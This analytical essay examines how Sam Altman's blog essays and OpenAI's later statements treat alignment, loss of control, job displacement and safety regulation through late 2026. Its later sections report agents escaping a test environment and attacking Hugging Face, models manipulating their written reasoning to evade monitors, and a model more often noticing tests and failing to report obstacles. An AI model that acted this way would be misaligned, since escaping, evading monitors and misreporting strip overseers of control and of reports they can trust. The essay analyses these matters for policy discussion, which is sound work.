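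Of the essays, "Three Observations" can most easily be read as treating alignment as mostly settled. Altman writes that the road looks fairly clear "technically speaking", but that public policy and collective opinion matter a lot. This implies that the remaining technical work is clearer than the public work. Alignment is at least partly technical, so it seems to be included in what he considers fairly clear.

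Mowshowitz read the sentence that way. In *major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety*, he told Altman not to "pretend that your technical problems are solved" and accused him of lying. The accusation goes too far, because two paragraphs later Altman expects unpopular "limitations related to AGI safety", which would make little sense if he thought AGI was already safe. Still, Altman could easily have named alignment as an exception but did not.

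In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman says the "least-likely part of the work" is behind us and identifies it as the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3, so he probably means capability again. Even if the claim covered alignment, it would offer limited comfort. If the original chance of finding those insights was 10% and the chance of solving alignment is 60%, the least likely part would be done, but there would still be a 40% chance of failing to solve alignment.

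Altman's remark about the lit path comes a few paragraphs after he lists alignment as a problem to solve. If the path includes alignment, alignment is presumably one of the "dark areas" he says are "receding fast", but he gives no evidence of progress on it. If he means only capability, the remark is less reassuring because it doesn't cover alignment.

### Safety as a kind of capability

Boaz Barak, who reviewed drafts of "Three Observations", makes a reasonable case in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* for treating safety and alignment as AI capabilities. A model that understands people better can follow their instructions better, and customers will pay for reliability as AI takes on more important work. On this view, a developer that keeps improving its models will solve many safety problems in the process.

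Barak sees some truth in this but argues that safety "will not be solved on its own", because institutions adapt slowly and technical safety work takes time. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. If the decline was steady, it was about 9% a year, or only about 60% over a decade. Barak thinks AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

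One of Altman's own reviewers thought an important part of the technical path was far from clear. He wants AI systems to follow detailed written rules as reliably as each use requires, and he admits, "We don't know how to do this today."

### Forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027

Altman's essays also contain forecasts that readers can check. In "Reflections", he wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". By June, he wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived.

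The effect on companies is harder to date. Lichtenberg reported in March 2026 that Altman thought AI had reached "major economic utility" in the previous few months, which suggests the end of 2025 or slightly later. Altman has a commercial interest in that claim, and he never said how large a "material" change would be. But he had written only that such a change "may" happen, and the forecast was roughly right.

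In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicted that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". The prediction was correct, and by December AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

The last forecast, that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do "tasks in the real world", is not yet due. Mowshowitz called the predictions bold, but pointed out that much depends on the word "may" and on what counts as a task or an insight. Factory robots have welded cars for decades, so Altman must mean something more general, but he doesn't say what.

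This is a good record, and it lends some weight to Altman's further predictions about capability. It provides very little evidence about alignment, which concerns what a system does with its abilities. An AI system that produces a correct proof can do mathematics, but it might still resist being shut down.

In "Three Observations", Altman supports his confidence by citing scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as developers spend more on it. The basic measure in these laws is how well the model predicts text or other data, and better prediction doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue what people want.

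A forecast about alignment would need a different measure. Altman could have predicted, for example, that by the end of 2026 OpenAI's models would deceive testers in fewer than one in 10,000 trials of a particular kind, but none of the four essays contains a forecast like that.

### Lamplighters and subsistence farmers

Altman is just as confident about society. He accepts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but writes that people can adapt "to almost anything". He supports this with historical examples: a lamplighter in "The Intelligence Age", and a subsistence farmer and the industrial revolution in "The Gentle Singularity".

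Altman imagines that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. Mowshowitz doubts this and suggests that, once the farmer got over the shock, he would judge modern jobs much as a farmer today would. Even if Altman is right, the example leaves out the years in between, as does the example of the lamplighter.

The lamplighter's trade is better documented. The University of Vermont's *Early Arc Lights* dates the arrival of electric light in New York to 1880. In 1893 the city still had only 1,500 electric street lights, compared with 26,500 gas lamps. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, a lamplighters' strike in April 1907 left most of Manhattan's streets dark. Papers Past's *Lamplighters Gone* reports that the last two gas lamplighters gave up their tools and began looking for other jobs in 1929.

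A journalist quoted in Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* recalled that a skilled lamplighter could support a large family and even send his eldest son to high school. The transition away from lamplighting took almost 50 years, so a man who started work in 1880 could have spent his whole career lighting lamps. That slow pace probably did the most to spare lamplighters hardship, and it is unlikely to recur if progress keeps accelerating as Altman expects.

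### How long adjustment took in Britain

Altman calls job change after the industrial revolution "a good recent example" of people finding new things to do and taking up new tools quickly. The early history of cotton partly supports him. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn created well-paid work for home handloom weavers, and many former spinners took it up.

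Factory owners later mechanised weaving too. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Over a few decades, a smaller number of factory workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions, replaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson quote other historians as saying that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity.

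The delay also appears in figures for the whole economy. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers eventually shared in the gains, but many who lived through the first period died before this happened. Allen finds that the owners of capital gained most in the meantime, as their share of national income rose from about 20% to more than 40%.

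Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this account. Using newer data, he finds that labour's share of income changed little and that profits grew at the expense of landowners. He attributes slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth, which averaged a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770. But he finds that real earnings rose by only about 12% between 1770 and 1820. He differs largely on who received the gains, and his findings offer little support for the idea that ordinary workers benefited quickly.

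Crafts concludes that anyone looking for a historical case of rapid automation greatly reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". This is a reasonable caution to pessimists about AI, but it also weakens Altman's example. If productivity grew slowly during the industrial revolution, we can't use the period to show how well people adapt to the much faster change he expects.

Altman may have been thinking of the later nineteenth century, since he writes "after the industrial revolution". If so, he is right about the outcome, but his example skips the hardest decades. Better machines also did not automatically make workers better off. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers needed new kinds of work, which became widespread only after about 1850, and enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right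 to bargain collectively.

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work labour did, "there would be no demand for labor". Looms never came close to doing all that work, but superintelligence might.

Altman argues that human work would survive because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Chess is evidence for this, since Mowshowitz notes that people still want to watch two humans play although computers are better. The same preference might protect some nurses, teachers and musicians. It would help less with work that customers never see, such as accounting, and customers would still need an income to pay for human service.

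By March 2026, Altman was less reassuring about the transition. According to Lichtenberg, Altman warned that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment", though he still believed people would eventually invent new roles.

### Problems left open

Altman treats some social problems as unsettled. In "Three Observations", he writes that the balance of power between capital and labour may need "early intervention", and that spreading the benefits of AGI more equally may need new ideas. He suggests a "compute budget" that would let everyone on earth use a lot of AI.

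Altman then says he sees many ways in which simply making intelligence as cheap as possible would have "the desired effect". This argument is more convincing for people as buyers than as workers. An accountant benefits when legal advice becomes cheaper but loses when accounting does. If most people earn their living by thinking, cheap intelligence could lower their wages as well as the prices they pay.

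In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman acknowledges that alignment and the bounds on users are unsettled. He also writes that abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give people anything else. He mentions good governance only in parentheses, but it is a large condition because governments would have to decide how to share the new wealth.

Altman says that a richer world could consider "new policy ideas we never could before", without naming any. Mowshowitz reports that the journalist Matt Yglesias wished Altman would say which ones. Mowshowitz thought silence was sensible, because naming painful trade-offs before they are unavoidable invites attacks. Ten months after the essay, OpenAI published a 13-page paper of proposals. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026), the company wanted to rethink everything from taxes to the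 length of the working day, and hoped to "kick-start" the conversation.

### Dangers the essays leave out

Altman never mentions that people could lose control of AI, not even to dismiss the idea, as Mowshowitz complained. Nor does he mention anyone using AI to make weapons. The wars in "The Intelligence Age" are over access to AI, and the misuse in "Three Observations" is surveillance. His warning in "The Gentle Singularity" that "some things will go really wrong" could include an attack, but he gives no example. The omission matters because aligning a model might not be enough to prevent an attack. Barak points out that someone determined to build a weapon won't give up when a model refuses to help, and may combine partial answers with other sources. He therefore wants developers to detect and investigate dangerous use as well as train models to refuse.

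"Reflections" treats competition only as a business matter. Altman mentions colleagues who left and became competitors, and says that rivals attack whichever company is in the lead. He doesn't consider that a developer might neglect safety to keep up. Mowshowitz describes a similar problem with OpenAI's stated intention to build agents that complement workers instead of replacing them. He argues that if replacing workers is more profitable, a company that refuses to do it will lose to a competitor that is willing to.

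Altman also doesn't say who would judge whether alignment is solved, although OpenAI had been more specific in 2023. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, the company called for independent audits before new systems are released and said independent review might at some point be needed before training begins.

Altman doesn't discuss what would happen if developers failed to solve alignment, but Barak does. He argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, beginning with the example of North Korea, whose leader he considers badly "misaligned" and heavily armed. His argument is open to dispute, but it at least gives readers a reason to think that failure might not be fatal.

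## What Altman and OpenAI said and did about the same risks elsewhere

Altman never mentions loss of control in the four essays, but it was a main subject of two posts he wrote in 2015 on the blog where he later published three of the essays. He was then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) noted, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

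### Two blog posts in 2015

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might end humanity without being hostile. It might pursue some unrelated goal, need resources that people were using, and wipe people out without caring about them either way. He compared this to how we wash bacteria off our hands because they get in our way, not because we wish them ill. He also doubted that people could prevent this outcome, and wrote that surviving the arrival of such a system "may not be possible."

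In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked all governments to regulate the technology's development. He suggested that developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network once they passed a certain checkpoint. A person might also have to approve each new version of any self-improving software, and outsiders might have to review parts of the code. He thought these rules would probably stop only accidental errors, but felt they were worth trying. He acknowledged that superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's problems, but in his opinion that was "not the default case".

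These were proposed conditions on building, and none of the four essays contains any. Altman could also be flippant about the danger. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In the same interview, he said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president.

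### "Planning for AGI and beyond" and the extinction statement

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", which OpenAI published under his name in February 2023, Altman promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". He wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and thought the leading developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased their computing power. He also wanted safety research to advance faster relative to capability than it had so far.

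Altman argued that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which developers had only "one shot to get it right". It probably would, but it could not remove them all, because some system will be the first able to escape its overseers. Experience with systems that could not escape is limited evidence of what that one will do.

The blogger Scott Alexander distrusted the post for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to get everything right at some indefinite future point. He worried that such a company would wait forever for a final proof of danger.

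Three months later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text. The statement contains no specific request to developers.

### How much of the earlier posts was about risk

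The table's figures for these posts follow the same counting rule as those for the four essays. They are estimates, given as ranges where applying the rule requires judgement.

| Text | Words | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machine intelligence, part 1" (2015) | About 1,060 | 0% | 33–38% |
| "Machine intelligence, part 2" (2015) | About 1,120 | 3–12% | 45–62% |
| "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023) | About 1,580 | 20–23% | 44–48% |
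| The four essays together (2024–2025) | 5,646 | 5% | 10% |

On the wide count, Altman gave risk four to five times as much space in 2015 and 2023 as in the four essays. The narrow count doesn't capture the discussion of risk in the first 2015 post, where he writes about machines killing everyone without using any form of "safe" or "align". For the second 2015 post, the narrow count depends mostly on whether "safeguards" is a form of "safe", and the wide count depends mostly on whether every proposed regulation is a call for care.

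The comparison is not entirely fair, because Altman wrote the 2015 posts specifically to warn people and propose regulation, so much of their content was bound to be about risk. "Planning for AGI and beyond" is a closer match for the essays, because in it he also promises abundance and explains OpenAI's plans.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

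The promised 20% was a share of OpenAI's computing power at the time of the promise. If that power grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total by the end. Still, the promise was unusually specific, with an amount and a deadline that outsiders could remember.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, where alignment work continued. But people outside the company could no longer tell what share of its resources that work received. Altman published "The Intelligence Age" four months after the departures.

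### What Altman told bankers and economists in 2025

On 22 July 2025, six weeks after "The Gentle Singularity", Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*, he described three kinds of risk:

- Bad actors could exploit superintelligence.
- People could lose control of AI, as in science fiction.
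- Society could come to depend on AI so heavily that human decision-making and oversight decay.

The first two are missing from the essay, but he evidently considered them worth mentioning to bankers and regulators that summer.

In October Altman described a version of the gradual danger to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview for Conversations with Tyler. He said that most people who think about AI safety worry either about misuse or about an AI that takes over on purpose. He found it "much scarier and more interesting" that a model might take over by accident. He said that if the whole world talked to one model, it could subtly convince people of something without intending to. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

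Altman said about a tenth of the world, or roughly 800 million people, would use ChatGPT that week, so even small effects could matter. If the model changed the opinion of one user in a hundred, that would be eight million people. The shift would also be hard to detect. On a question that divides people evenly, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point.

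This danger is hard to reconcile with Altman's two-step plan in "The Gentle Singularity", because it comes from wide distribution and developers could hardly rule it out before hundreds of millions of people were using the system. In the same interview, he said that in his "most likely story" of how the world improves, OpenAI puts a great superintelligence in everybody's hands and people work out the rest. He did not mention solving alignment first, although he later imagined a superintelligence that had passed its safety tests.

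### From distributing to building

Three weeks after that interview, OpenAI stated a stricter condition in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), writing that developers should not deploy superintelligence until they can "robustly align and control" it. This condition applies at deployment, an earlier step than the wide distribution in Altman's condition. Until it is met, it would stop a developer from releasing a superintelligence even to a few trusted customers.

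The 2025 condition could stop a developer from using the system in-house, depending on what "deploy" means. A year later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safeguards for internal and external deployment separately. In that usage, the condition covers both. It also requires developers to be able to control the system, a requirement Altman had left out of his first step. But it does not forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. OpenAI mentioned that the whole field might slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, but only as a decision that research could inform.

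Over the next year, Altman and the company moved the condition earlier still.

| Date | Condition | Step it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Solve alignment, then distribute superintelligence widely | Distributing |
| November 2025 | Do not deploy superintelligence without robust alignment and control | Deploying |
| April 2026 | At times, solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work" | Probably building |
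| September 2026 | Slow or stop work on systems that OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard | Building and deploying |
| November 2026 | Show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold | Building |

The April condition comes from "Our principles", where Altman lists "alignment, safety, or societal problems" together. It is his closest later equivalent to "technically and societally", and it is stronger because OpenAI's own work would have to wait. It is also vague, since he expects such "periods" but doesn't say what would begin or end one.

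These changes were more in public statements than in company policy. OpenAI had already promised, in its framework for dangerous capabilities, to halt development at the "Critical" level, but few readers of Altman's blog would have known that.

In the November 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman also abandoned the assumption in the June 2025 two-step plan that solving alignment was enough to begin distribution. They now wanted a limit on capability as well, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

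They proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to track progress. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity could help show when a model had reached a threshold, but not whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI's proposal has no fixed upper limit, but a developer that had to prove its safeguards at every threshold could face long delays. The education writer Stephen Downes therefore overstated the point when he called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

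### The pause, and two Astra models

OpenAI had to apply its safety conditions in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Altman visited Congress the next day and said he supported legislation to slow development, as Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported. He wanted others to slow down too because no single laboratory thought it could do so alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

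OpenAI did slow down unilaterally to some extent. In August it paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The pause partly answers Alexander's comparison with an oil company, but it came after an attack on another company, when the danger was no longer hypothetical.

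In early September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The company had promised to halt at that level only until its safeguards were good enough, so the release did not necessarily break the promise. However, OpenAI had written the standard and judged its own compliance, and in August it had said it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported on 28 September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of what customers want from an agent, but it can also lead the agent to look for a way around a restriction when it should stop and ask. This shows that a finished model can fail OpenAI's bar, although the condition took effect at release,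 after the company had built the model.

Altman also argued for a wider slowdown that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that he had discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reported that in public he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing AI did not mean stopping innovation. His proposals had come to resemble the checkpoints and outside reviews he had suggested in 2015.

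### "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" and its critics

OpenAI made its most detailed proposals on social problems in its April 2026 paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that the paper's ideas ranged from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Altman's essays had lacked specific ideas of this kind.

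Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman that she had heard most of what was in the paper there in 2023 and 2024. She saw a gap "between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms to achieve them". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that such large changes would not happen without a lot of political work, and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to put its money and lobbying skill behind the proposals.

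Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor was Brockman. It had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin had also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's law while legislators were debating it.

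These criticisms are about conduct, so a better paper could not have answered them. OpenAI's later support for state laws is a better reply. Chris Lehane, whom Goldman describes as a force behind the group's lobbying, wrote that September that OpenAI supported both laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he also endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

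### Why the essays say so little about risk

Altman proposed specific safety conditions in a short 2015 post on the same blog as the later essays, and he set another when he launched Sora. The simplest explanation for the essays' brevity on safety, that people don't expect a safety plan in a short, optimistic blog post, therefore seems incomplete, though it explains their tone fairly well.

Altman may have left the details to other documents, since OpenAI had published much more about safety by the time he wrote "The Gentle Singularity". That would explain why he did not describe the company's tests or thresholds, but not why he left out loss of control. The other documents also did more than add detail, because the November 2025 condition on deployment was stricter than anything in the essays.

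People often combine two explanations, audience and fundraising, but the evidence for them differs. The Federal Reserve talk supports the audience explanation. Within six weeks, Altman wrote a reassuring essay for the public and listed loss of control as a risk when speaking to financial regulators. His beliefs are unlikely to have changed much in that time.

Fundraising may have encouraged the essays' optimism, but it doesn't predict when Altman talked about danger. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in May that Altman was softening his warnings about work as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. But his warnings about losing control grew stronger over the following months, while the sale was still pending. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that pausing could put OpenAI on a different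 release schedule from Anthropic, which was preparing its own share sale. Altman had also written at length about existential risk in 2023, when OpenAI already had shareholders.

Altman may also have changed his mind about how urgent the danger was. He still mentioned it in July 2025, so he had not stopped believing in it, but by that October he was more interested in accidental persuasion than in the indifferent machine he had described ten years earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, he told a podcast that it was "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported. This suggests that the danger had seemed more abstract to him when he was writing the essays.

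The explanation that best fits this record is that Altman was trying to reassure the public and also felt less urgency than he had in 2015 or would in 2026. Public statements cannot show how much each factor mattered. Drafts of the essays would help, especially if they showed that Altman had cut a passage on loss of control. Any private estimate of the risk that he made at the time would also help.

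### "Technically" in December 2026

By OpenAI's account, nobody has met the technical half of Altman's condition. In September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the company as admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

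One of OpenAI's main safety methods is also becoming less reliable. Its researchers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of bad intentions. According to Pachocki, advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and models can now finish some complicated tasks without writing out any reasoning.

OpenAI reported mixed results for its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, when it announced them in November. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes some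 of the good results weaker evidence than they look.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had since introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra. This partly closes a gap in "The Gentle Singularity", which included no condition to prevent a developer from using an unaligned system in-house.

The pressure on these checks is growing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the organisation's research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed some human help. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to build defences. Kahn calls this circular because it responds to powerful AI by building more powerful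 AI. The argument could still be right if the new models improve defence more than attack, but nobody can count on that in advance.

### "Societally" in December 2026

Society has made more visible progress, mainly through three state laws. Lehane says OpenAI supports all of them.

| State | Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
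| New York | RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

The laws have already affected what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code. The Illinois audits should matter more, because someone other than the developer will check the developer's work.

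These are mostly duties to publish, report and accept inspection. They leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the developer, and Lehane himself wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". The penalties are also modest. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

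OpenAI wants Congress to make national rules mandatory, a considerable change from November 2025, when it argued that most existing AI needed little extra regulation and objected to a "50-state patchwork". It now encourages states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard.

Even a good national safety law would cover only part of what "societally" could mean. The three state laws do not provide an income for people who lose their jobs, or settle the "broad bounds" within which Altman wants users to be free. Incident reports also would not easily capture the danger he told Cowen he found scarier, because a model could slowly change what millions of people believe without ever causing a reportable incident.
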